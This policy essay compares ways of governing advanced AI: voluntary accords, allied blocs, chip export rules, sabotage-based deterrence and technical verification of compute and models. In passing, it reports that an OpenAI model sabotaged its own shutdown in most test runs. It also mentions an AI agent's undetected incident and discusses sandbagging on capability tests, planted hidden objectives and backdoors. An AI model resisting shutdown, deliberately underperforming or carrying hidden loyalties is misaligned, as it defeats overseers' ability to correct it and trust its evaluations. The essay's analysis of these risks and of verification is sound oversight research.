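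Trump signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is in operation, and Trump called it "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

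If an executive were secretly training a model to obey him, an independent auditor who reported to the board might still find out before the company sold the model to an army. But the accord would not help if the board approved of the plan or the president had asked for it. Ball's plan gives companies a legal reward for joining and something to lose if they misbehave, while the accord relies on their reputations and the president's goodwill. Neither arrangement requires an American company to warn a foreign government, so Australia could have waited just as long under either one to hear about the Medicare breach.

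### A circle of trusted partners

Governments can also cooperate in groups that exclude their rivals. The United States launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the chips, minerals, energy and transport that AI depends on. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) names Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel as the other signatories of its founding declaration. The signatories wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", or reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure customers. The EU, Germany, the Netherlands and Greece joined in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), a Swedish trade-press report that cites the *Financial Times*.

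On 15 November 2026, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the full text. The signatories agree to protect "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". The former are goods, software, materials and knowledge that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military advantage or undue economic leverage. The latter includes the ports, power supplies and networks that AI supply chains need. The text refers throughout to "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term, and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

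Signatories call the protection of these things "a shared endeavor" and resolve to set up working groups. The State Department has proposed five, including one on security and resilience. The declaration contains no duty to warn or assist another member, no capability threshold, no voting rule and no penalty. It also does not cover a coup or an AI system that escapes human control. So far it is an agreed statement of purpose, which the working groups would have to turn into a mutual support mechanism.

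The best argument for this approach comes from Erez Askal, head of Israel's National AI Directorate, who says in Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* that countries achieve technological sovereignty through deep alliances, not isolation. A country that must depend on others can at least choose partners whose interests are close to its own. A small group of like-minded states should also reach agreement faster than the United Nations.

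Days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to the agreement's vague definitions, its use of the term "superintelligence" and the risk to their freedom to make their own rules. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, predicted that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign a week after the others, according to Anews.

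The United States also wants its partners to choose between American and Chinese AI initiatives. In a leaked letter, the State Department told 35 partner nations that they could not belong to both, according to *The US is about to make its allies pick a side* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Chinese initiative is the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO). Kazakhstan joined both within about three weeks, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. A closed group can guard its secrets better, but an AI emergency could easily start outside it. If membership discourages a government from working with WAICO countries, that government may have fewer contacts in such an emergency.

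### The charge that China would cheat

*Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026), published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, argues that China wants AI arms control because it would gain from it. Dodge and Hochberg expect that American courts would make American companies obey a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They also argue that China is behind in frontier models and chips, so it would benefit from slowing everyone else while it sped up. They want the United States to develop AI as quickly as possible and to deny chips, cloud computing, software and skilled people to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. They think the West's hold on key inputs could last close to ten years if the controls were strict.

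The motive they describe is plausible, but their two reasons amount to one, because slowing everyone else helps China only if China breaks the agreement. If China obeyed a limit, it would also stop its own companies from advancing, and a cap near current levels might preserve America's lead. The case therefore depends on the evidence that China would break the agreement.

Dodge and Hochberg's main historical examples are the Treaty of Versailles and Soviet arms control. By their own account, other governments knew that Germany was violating Versailles but lacked the will to respond. This is evidence that detection is not enough, but not that violations are undetectable. The Soviet record is mixed. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining a treaty that banned such weapons but had no inspections. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which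 had intrusive inspections, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles. American satellites also found a Soviet radar station that broke the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and the Soviet Union eventually agreed to dismantle it. These cases suggest that cheating depends a good deal on how closely the other side can monitor compliance.

The evidence on China itself is thinner. Dodge and Hochberg say that it has avoided its obligations under trade agreements, but they give no case of China violating an arms control treaty. They describe a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on about 30 targets, with about four successful intrusions. They also cite a Reuters review of Chinese tender documents that found at least 11 organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services, and fraud charges in Singapore over the destination of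 servers containing Nvidia chips. These examples show that Chinese buyers and spies can get around American controls, but China never agreed to those controls, so the examples are weak evidence of whether it would break a promise of its own.

The smuggling cases also count against Dodge and Hochberg's remedy, because customs officers who cannot track chips well enough to enforce a treaty will also struggle to keep chips from China. If officers can track the chips, their records could also help to verify a treaty. Dodge and Hochberg are right that a model can switch from drafting a legal brief to drafting a phishing campaign without any visible change. That makes limits on use very hard to check, but it is a weaker objection to limits on large training runs, which researchers have proposed technical methods to verify.

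Dodge and Hochberg disclose in a footnote that Claude largely wrote the section on the state of AI, with their editing. That section contains almost all their evidence about AI and their most detailed argument against verification, so it deserves close checking. It also describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when researchers had not told it to allow shutdown. They take this as a sign that models are starting to protect themselves, but do not explain how faster development would keep such models under control. They give good reasons to refuse an AI treaty that relies on trust, but do not show that every treaty would fail.

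### Controlling rented computing power

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on 16 November 2026 that comes close to what Dodge and Hochberg want. US law already stopped Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but they could often rent the same chips in another country's data centre. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS will take comments until 19 January 2027, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

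The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to restricted companies. These are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. A data centre that starts renting out chips to these companies above that amount after delivery also needs a licence, and those already doing so have 90 days from 19 November to get one. If a data centre's operator will not say who its customers are, BIS will presume the supplier knows that they are restricted companies, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains.

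BIS measures the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which takes account of how many operations a chip does and how many bits each one uses:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion eight-bit operations a second, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. The limit of 12 million TPP therefore equals about 758 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) attributes to TechCrunch. At half their maximum speed, 758 H100s would take about 15 days to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would stop all training, and just over four years to reach the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold Belfield proposed. The rule would make it hard to train a new frontier model on rented chips, but it would still allow a great deal of smaller work. A customer could also spread separate jobs over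 several unconnected data centres and stay below the limit at each.

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would also restrict the supply of chips, but a country could regain access by following safety rules. Under the BIS rule, access depends mainly on where a company or its parent has its headquarters. The rule gives a Chinese developer little reason to test its models more carefully, because better testing alone would not qualify it for access. The rule is meant to keep computing power from rivals, and it reduces the danger of an accident only by slowing them down.

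It supports the argument that a single government can act quickly, because it took effect three days after BIS released it and needed no foreign consent. It also shows some of the drawbacks. WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for every part of it, since BIS had previously advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service. Congress has considered a bill to extend that authority but has not passed it.

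The rule also applies to America's own partners. Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company whose supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates faces a separate licence requirement and that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approved status. Singapore, the Emirates and Israel had signed the San Francisco Declaration the day before BIS released the rule. Washington may have good reason to worry about smuggling through some of these countries, but the declaration gave them no vote on the US response.

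Europeans have a similar complaint. The Netherlands and France oppose an American bill that would further restrict sales to China by ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. In IO+'s *ASML, Airbus and Siemens launch European tech coalition* (2026), the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, says that both the United States and China have restricted access to advanced technology over the past year. Allies who join a group to escape dependence on China may become more dependent on the United States.

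### Deterrence by sabotage

Denying chips does not stop a rival that already has enough. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) adds a threat to sabotage the rival's project. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, proposed it with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the AI data company Scale AI.

Deterrence proposals start from the fear that a rival's success could be as dangerous as its failure. If one country built AI far better than anyone else's and kept control of it, that country might use it to develop a weapon that overcomes other countries' defences, for example by revealing where their nuclear submarines are. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either way, other governments have a reason to stop the project before it is finished.

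Hendrycks and colleagues argue that such a project is easier to sabotage than to protect. It needs large data centres with power and cooling, and a staff that foreign intelligence services can spy on or recruit. They estimate that moving the data centres underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Even then, the project would be vulnerable to insiders and hackers. A government that understands this should expect its bid for dominance to fail, so it has little reason to try. The result would be a standoff without a treaty. Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists between the leading AI powers, although no government has declared MAIM its policy.

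The trigger is a "destabilizing" project, meaning a bid for unilateral dominance that could also end in loss of control. The clearest case is what the paper calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors. The paper's example is 10,000 copies of a system that can do world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. The paper says that people who started such a process at full speed would very probably lose control of it.

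States would respond first with espionage, then with covert interference in training and open cyberattacks. Physical attacks on data centres or power plants would come later, and wider hostilities last. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary.

To keep such a standoff stable, each side would have to know that the other was ready to act, and understand the steps of escalation well enough not to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. Countries would place big data centres far from cities, and separate those that run ordinary consumer services from those used for dangerous projects. They would keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Inspections, possibly by AI systems that report only whether a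 site is complying, would reduce reliance on spies. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. They do not intend the standoff to last for decades.

MAIM therefore needs more cooperation than its name suggests. A government that refuses inspections and limits because it expects its rivals to cheat would also struggle to trust their promises not to fortify data centres. The United States withdrew in 2002 from the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences.

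### Whether the threat would deter

How reliable sabotage must be to deter a country depends on what that country could gain and lose. Let G be what it would gain from a successful bid for dominance, C what it would lose from a failed one, and p the chance that its rivals stop the bid. The bid is worthwhile if (1 − p) × G is greater than p × C, so deterrence requires p to be greater than G ÷ (G + C). The table gives illustrative values.

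| Gain from success, compared with the cost of failure | Chance of being stopped needed to deter |
|---|---|
| One hundredth as large | 1% |
| Equal | 50% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

Even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter a nuclear attack, because retaliation could destroy the attacker's own country. A state developing advanced AI has much less to lose if rivals would only disable a data centre, and it might gain lasting control of world affairs. Sabotage would therefore have to work almost every time to deter it. Threatening wider hostilities gives the state more to lose, but that threat is harder to believe. Leaders who feared losing control of their own AI would see less to gain from building it, so persuading them that the danger is real might deter them as much as preparing cyberattacks.

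Rivals would also need to detect the project in advance. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they cannot show whether it is serving customers or running an intelligence recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues expect spies to supply the missing information, and they describe most AI companies as easy to penetrate. Spies could plausibly obtain a company's plans and messages, but they seem less likely to find signs that an AI system is getting out of control, since OpenAI itself needed 55 days to discover what its own agent had done to Australia's Medicare portal. The trigger is also vague, because companies already use AI in research and could gradually hand over more of it, with no obvious point at which humans had stopped doing the work.

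David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft halt, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that deterrence would need earlier red lines based on what outsiders can observe. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to MAIM's critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that deterrence can work without an exact line and that the alternatives are worse. A state may hold back because it does not know how far it can go. But an unclear threat also makes it easier to sabotage a harmless project by mistake, or to ignore a dangerous one for too long.

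Timing matters because sabotage has to succeed before the leader gains an overwhelming advantage:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to dominance

Suppose that a project needs five years of progress at the ordinary rate to achieve dominance. If research ran ten times faster, it would need six months, and a rival that took 55 days to notice would still have about four months to act. If research ran 100 times faster, the project would need only 18 days and would finish before the rival noticed. MAIM could therefore work against a fairly fast recursion but fail completely against a very fast one. Nobody knows which is more likely. If governments respond by acting earlier, they will have weaker evidence that the project is dangerous.

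Dispersed computing would weaken MAIM more slowly. If compute needs continued to fall threefold each year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,700 in three years, which would be much easier to hide, bury or divide among several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could help once development needed fewer machines, but the government being inspected would have to admit them. A country trying to dominate its rivals would probably still want every chip it could get, since a larger cluster would take it further ahead. Dispersal would therefore help small countries and criminal groups before it protected a leading power. Sabotage also could not destroy model weights already copied elsewhere.

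The greatest danger is that an attack would start a war. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr criticised the comparison with nuclear deterrence and warned that attacks on AI projects could escalate. Under nuclear deterrence, a country retaliates after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM it would attack first because of what a rival might soon be able to do. If the targeted data centre also served hospitals or the armed forces, its owner might not believe that the attack was limited.

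History offers limited support for the claim that states will act. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that Bertrand Russell proposed preventive strikes on the Soviet Union and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, and the Soviet Union and China both built nuclear weapons. States have attacked nuclear programmes in Iraq, Syria and Iran, none of which had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. These cases suggest that a nuclear power would be more willing to sabotage a weak country than to sabotage another nuclear power.

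Covert cyberattacks are less likely to cause a war. Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, did not lead to one. Hendrycks and colleagues add that training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so a victim might not notice sabotage. However, an attack that looks like a software fault does not deter anyone. An attack that everyone can identify is a better deterrent, but it puts more pressure on the victim to respond. MAIM's supporters can answer that rivals need to know only about the general threat, not each attack. That is reasonable if the aim is to slow a project, but a leader who has suffered only unexplained delays may buy more chips and try again.

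MAIM is more convincing as an account of what frightened governments might do than as a plan for keeping AI under control. Its threats might discourage an open race for dominance, especially if development is slow and easy to observe, but they would not stop a leader from using existing AI to seize power at home.

### States outside the circle

For a country that has no frontier AI and is outside the allied group, domestic rules are the easiest to copy, since any government can decide which AI its own ministries buy. If Ball's certificates existed, the country could require certified products without employing its own testers. But it could not make a foreign developer answer questions, and the White House accord gives it no right to see an auditor's findings.

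Places in Pax Silica tend to go to countries with something useful to offer. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama joined in June 2026, and E-International Relations' *Between Pax Silica and WAICO* notes that Helberg welcomed them for their minerals, logistics, infrastructure and digital services. Kazakhstan has minerals and cheap electricity. A poor country with none of these has little to bargain with. The BIS rule may even treat its companies as restricted customers, because the list in Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) includes Haiti, the Central African Republic and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Few companies there would want to rent the equivalent of 758 H100s, so the immediate harm is probably small, but the limit would affect any large data centre project they planned with foreign help.

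Outsiders have other suppliers. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) finds that China, India and the Gulf states are giving countries in the Global South more choice. A government that can change supplier has some protection against being cut off, provided no supplier demands exclusivity, but it still has no say in how safely its suppliers develop AI.

Under MAIM, outsiders would benefit without contributing if the threat of sabotage prevented a disastrous race, but they would have no say in which projects were judged dangerous or when to attack them. Some could also become targets, because American companies are building large data centres abroad and a rival might prefer to strike one outside the United States. A government that wants the investment could ask for inspections, an agreed way to shut the site down and a promise of warning before any attack, but MAIM does not entitle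 it to any of these.

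## Whether states could verify each other's commitments

Deterrence and treaties both depend on knowing what a rival is doing with its computers. No international system exists for checking this, but researchers have outlined several since 2023, and by 2026 a few companies were testing parts of them on real hardware.

A brief from the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines AI verification as the ability to attest independently to things like how developers trained a system, what it can do and whether they tested its safety properly. To verify commitments to mutual support, states would also need other evidence. Sales records and satellite images can help show where AI chips are, but only records from inside a data centre show what the chips are doing. Somebody has to test a model to learn how it behaves, and inspectors would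 have to see who holds the passwords and keys to learn who can command it. A promise to report incidents is even harder to check, because the evidence of a breach is the absence of a report.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews, focuses on chips and proposes that states declare their large computing clusters and what they use them for. Inspectors would then check that the declared work took place, that it followed the rules, that the declared clusters did nothing else, and that no large cluster was left undeclared. A government that wanted to cheat would exploit the weakest of these checks. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching misuse in a declared data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden one, the government would build a hidden one, and the system would have only about a 20%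 chance of catching it.

### Finding the chips

A chip registry would record each advanced AI chip when it left the factory, and every later owner until the chip was destroyed. No international registry exists. New chips would be fairly easy to include because a few factories make nearly all of them. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that chips already sold would be much harder to trace, especially smuggled ones, which may have left no financial or supply-chain records.

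A location check would show whether a registered chip was still where its owner claimed. In one method, a server at a known place sends the chip a message and times its signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay a reply to make the chip seem further away but cannot make it seem nearer. A radius of 1,000 kilometres is enough to tell Texas from Shanghai but not Singapore from Malaysia, so states would need servers close to the data centres.

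The location check fails if somebody extracts the chip's secret signing key and uses it to respond from another machine, and a disconnected chip can't respond. Barnett therefore wants the next generation of chips to stop working unless they keep confirming their location. This would make the check more reliable, but whoever ran the system might be able to shut down another country's computers. Neither a registry nor a location check shows what a chip is computing.

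### Records kept by the chip

Much of the later work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a Google DeepMind language model. A large model does not fit on one chip during training, so each chip holds a piece of the weights. Under Shavit's design, each chip's built-in software would save a copy of its piece at random moments and compute a hash, a short string that identifies the data. The developer would keep a transcript of the whole run, including the training data, the settings and intermediate versions of the weights. When an inspector found a hash on a chip, the developer would have to produce a transcript showing the training run that produced it. Because the timing would be random, the developer could not know when to swap in harmless weights before a copy was made.

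Baker and colleagues would build on two features that some chips already have. Secure boot allows a chip to start only with approved system software, which could then sign a certificate for every job the chip ran. Confidential computing lets two parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without revealing the data to each other. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, according to *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026).

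These features could give inspectors the clearest view of a chip's work, but they are the easiest to attack for the chip's owner, who can handle it for as long as he likes. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's security technologies of this kind. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself after manufacture. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre chips Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion.

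Rival states would also worry that the manufacturer had hidden something in the chip. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) explain that nobody can check the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They expect existing chip features to be useful soon, but new ones would take years to design and more years to spread as owners replaced their chips.

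### Watching the data centre from outside the chip

Engineers can attach separate devices to the equipment around an AI chip instead of relying on the chip itself. A network tap copies a random sample of the data passing between chips, servers or racks. During training, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the weights, while chips running a finished model exchange much less data. A tap could therefore help expose training disguised as running a model for customers. Analysts could also compare the recorded traffic with the developer's account of the job.

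A tap could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides use the same simple, published design. The owner of the data centre would scan the taps, take apart a random sample and limit what information the taps could send out. Taps do not need the most advanced manufacturing, so rivals could make them together in an older factory that both could watch.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a design from MIRI, separates recording from analysis. Taps would capture the evidence in a record that nobody could later change. Computers with no outside connection would later check random samples from that record. Neither side would need to trust a chip made by the other.

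Power meters offer a cruder check. A cluster doing secret work may run its declared jobs unusually slowly, use more electricity than those jobs need, or show an unusual pattern of power use. Measurement error limits what this check can detect. If the meters and the calculations behind them were accurate to within 2% in a data centre with 100,000 H100s, the work of 2,000 chips could go undetected. Those chips would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft halt within six days, but would need more than a year and a half to reach Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Power meters are therefore much more useful for enforcing a high limit than a low one.

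Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months. This is plausible for the devices alone. But Baker and colleagues list as unsolved the central problem of analysis, which is how to show from network data that a cluster ran only the job its owner declared. It would also take time to learn whether the devices could withstand a government determined to fool them.

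Small field tests have begun. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the engineering company Amodo, describes the company's pilot, which combines network taps with re-running on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a testbed of H100 servers that another company, Lucid Computing, runs inside a research cluster. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, the cluster runs live jobs, and the government-funded institute that hosts it decides how to attack the system without showing Lucid the plan in advance. Under a protocol agreed before testing begins, the institute's team publishes its results, including negative ones.

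Independent attackers make this more informative than a company's own demonstration, but Amodo's account gives no detection or false-alarm rates. One rack is also far smaller than a data centre with tens of thousands of chips. A second Lucid site, in California, offers researchers free access to a real data centre, but Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide* describes a single cabinet with no guarantee of AI chips.

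### Re-running a sample of the work

An inspector with a training transcript could start from one saved version of the weights, repeat the next stretch of training and see whether the result matched the next saved version. Repeating a random 1% of the run would take about 1% of the original computation and could still expose a developer who had lied about a large part of the run.

A re-run is unlikely to match the original exactly because small differences between machines build up over time. Inspectors must therefore accept a near match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to construct a false transcript that looks right. Baker and colleagues say that researchers still need tests to detect code and data designed for this purpose. Re-running also confirms only the work that a developer has declared, so inspectors would have to combine re-running with taps or power readings to detect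 a second run on other chips.

The developer would not want to hand a rival its training data and weights. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. The developer's own machines would first produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, like Shavit's hashes, that identify the data without revealing it. When the developer later brought the data to the neutral site, the strings would prove that it was the same data. Programs that both sides had agreed on would run the tests, and only the results would leave the building. Nobody has built such a site, and the two sides would have to agree on where to put it.

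### Inspectors and random sampling

Physical inspection remains useful because faking a digital signal is easier than hiding damage to a chip. Under Shavit's plan, an inspector would check the chip's serial number, read its stored hashes and look for tampering. If a government did not want foreigners in its data centres, it could send the chips selected for inspection to a neutral site. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would at first need continuous physical access to the monitored chips, but could visit less often once better devices were available.

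Inspectors do not have to examine every chip. If a fraction f of the registered chips is being misused and inspectors choose s chips at random, then:

chance of finding at least one misused chip = 1 − (1 − f)^s

If 1% of chips are misused and inspectors check 300, the chance that none of those 300 was misused is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding a misused chip. That chance depends heavily on the fraction of chips misused, but very little on the total number of chips as long as the sample is a small part of it.

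| Registered chips being misused | Inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

The formula assumes that an inspector always recognises a misused chip. If the inspector recognises only half of them, 300 inspections give a 78% chance of detection instead of 95%. Inspectors can also mistake innocent chips for misused ones. If one innocent chip in 1,000 looks suspicious, 300 inspections have a 26% chance of producing at least one false alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest that states respond to ambiguous evidence with a request for clarification and a focused investigation before they demand a temporary shutdown or impose partial penalties.

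Shavit estimated how many inspectors would be needed, using a fuller version of this calculation that also accounts for how often chips save their weights. He assumed ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, and a training run of about 10²⁵ FLOP. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

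The number of inspectors needed rises as the limit falls, because a smaller training run can use fewer chips. On the same assumptions, enforcing Belfield's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 23 inspectors, while enforcing the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in the draft halt would take about 2,300. If states cut a limit to a third of its level every year to keep up with better algorithms, they would have to triple the number of inspectors every year.

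Sampling chips from a register cannot detect chips that are missing from it. Suppose a country has ten million registered chips, all used legally, and 10,000 H100s in an undeclared building. Inspectors could examine every registered chip and find no violations, while the hidden chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in 28 hours and 10²⁶ FLOP in about four months.

Inspectors would have to look for the missing chips another way, for example by comparing the number that factories made with the number that owners registered or destroyed. Those records would need to be extremely accurate, because with an error of just one chip in 1,000, inspectors could miss all 10,000 in the example.

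### Intelligence and whistleblowers

Spies, satellites and employees can sometimes reveal what a register leaves out. Governments already collect intelligence without needing anyone's permission, and it is useful for finding a large data centre or an unexplained demand for electricity. Harack and colleagues doubt that it could reliably follow all the computations inside a rival's data centres. A government may also be unable to share its evidence with other states without exposing its sources or methods, which makes a joint response harder.

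Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and states could set one up much sooner than a network of taps. An international version would give employees a confidential way to report violations and some protection afterwards. Inspectors could also interview staff and compare their accounts. How well this works depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. If each of 200 people had a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. These figures assume that each person decides independently, but a government could choose loyal staff and threaten their families.

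AI could weaken this method because, if AI systems did most of the research, a secret project might need only 20 people who knew about it instead of 200. Scher and colleagues would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence to enforce their research ban, partly because relatively few people have the necessary skills. Barnett acknowledges that automated research would make restrictions aimed at people far less effective.

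### Testing a model's behaviour

A state could know the location and activity of every chip and still not know whether a model was safe to use. An audit for secret loyalties would look for signs that the model secretly served a particular person or group. With black-box access, auditors could only ask the model questions and read its answers. With white-box access, they could also examine its weights and perhaps its training data.

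Random questions are a poor way to find a loyalty that its creator has tried to hide. If the loyalty affected one request in a million, 300 random tests would have a 0.03% chance of triggering it, and auditors would need about three million tests for a 95% chance. A plotter could choose a much rarer trigger. In 2022, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, somebody can plant a hidden flaw in a classifier, a kind of AI model, that no feasible amount of questioning will find. A model that passes its tests may therefore still have a hidden flaw, although the proof does not show that a plotter could easily give a chatbot complex political loyalties.

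Auditors are better able to find a model's hidden aims when they have deeper access to it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. The experiment shows that audits can work, but the researchers had planted the aim for the exercise and did not have the resources of a state trying to defeat the auditors. A foreign developer would also be least willing to share its weights and training data, the access that helped the teams most.

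A model that can tell it is being tested might also mislead auditors by deliberately doing badly on tests for dangerous abilities. A state that relied on a capability threshold could then approve a system well above it. Harack and colleagues include this tactic, known as sandbagging, among the open problems.

#### Whether the audited model is the one in use

A supplier could show auditors a clean model and then sell a ministry a different one. Comparing hashes could show that the ministry's file of weights matched the audited one, but not that its servers were running that file. Signed certificates from the chips could show what the servers were running, if both sides trusted the chips. Without that trust, auditors could record some of the answers the ministry received, run the same requests through the audited model and compare the answers. Amodo's pilot uses a method of this kind, called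 DiFR, which allows for small numerical differences between machines.

Re-running could also expose secret instructions. If the supplier had added one to the ministry's request, re-running the declared request without it would usually produce a different answer. But the supplier might change the model for only a few important decisions, which a small sample would probably miss. Checking every answer would remove this problem but roughly double the computing needed.

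Proving who can command a system is harder. Engineers can show that a military model accepts orders only with two officers' digital keys, but they cannot tell from the computer records whether one officer has secretly obtained both. Any evidence of that would have to come from staff, inspections and the chain of command. A promise made in peacetime might also mean little during a coup, when whoever controls the building can change the rules.

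#### Audits without giving away secrets

Some of the technology for private audits already works. In a demonstration Harack describes, the non-profit OpenMined, Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic each checked the code for a test before running it on data they did not reveal to one another. Keeping the data secret protects the auditor as well as the developer. A test of whether a model would help someone make biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a developer who knew the questions could train the model to pass.

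Restricting the output limits what an auditor could steal. A thousand pass-or-fail results contain at most 1,000 bits of information, far too few to copy the weights of a leading open model, which take up about a terabyte, or eight trillion bits. However, one bit may be enough to reveal a state secret, such as whether a military uses a model to plan submarine patrols.

Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could already use this approach at scale for commercial models. He does not assume it would protect state secrets, because the industry did not design confidential computing to resist attacks by great powers. The demonstration supports that distinction, since its three participants were cooperating. Australia and a friendly supplier could probably use this kind of audit soon, but the United States and China would need something much stronger.

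### Which commitments states could check

Harack and colleagues rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them in 2025 or after five years of serious effort. They made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers could train large models across many small sites and that algorithms would improve quickly. Their main positive finding is that states could probably verify rules on computing in data centres after that effort, but not before. The table uses their ratings for joint projects, data-centre rules, emergency detection and weapons. The other entries follow from the strengths and weaknesses of the tools above.

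| Commitment | When states could check it | Main evidence, or main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Staff an emergency contact point | Now | Unannounced test calls |
| Contribute chips or money to a joint project | Now | Members can see what the project receives and uses |
| Switch off a known data centre | Now, if inspectors can enter | Inspectors can confirm that the chips have no power |
| Keep registered chips below a training limit | After development work | Taps, power meters and re-running, all still at an early stage |
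| Use only an audited model | Soon between partners, later between rivals | Rivals cannot yet trust the chips or protect state secrets |
| Detect AI emergencies and respond to them | Perhaps after development work | Monitoring has to work quickly as well as accurately |
| Limit AI in weapons | Only to a limited extent, even after development work | Armies will not expose how their weapons work |
| Report every incident | No credible method | Nobody can count incidents that both developer and victim have missed or hidden |
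| Keep models free of secret loyalties | No credible method | Audits can find a loyalty but cannot prove that there is none |
| Delete every copy of a model | No credible method | Copies are cheap and easy to hide |

Most commitments that states can check now are either modest or very blunt. Switching off a data centre, for example, is easy to verify but also ends all the permitted work there. Research on verification largely aims to help inspectors tell forbidden work from permitted work, so that states can limit the forbidden work without stopping the rest.

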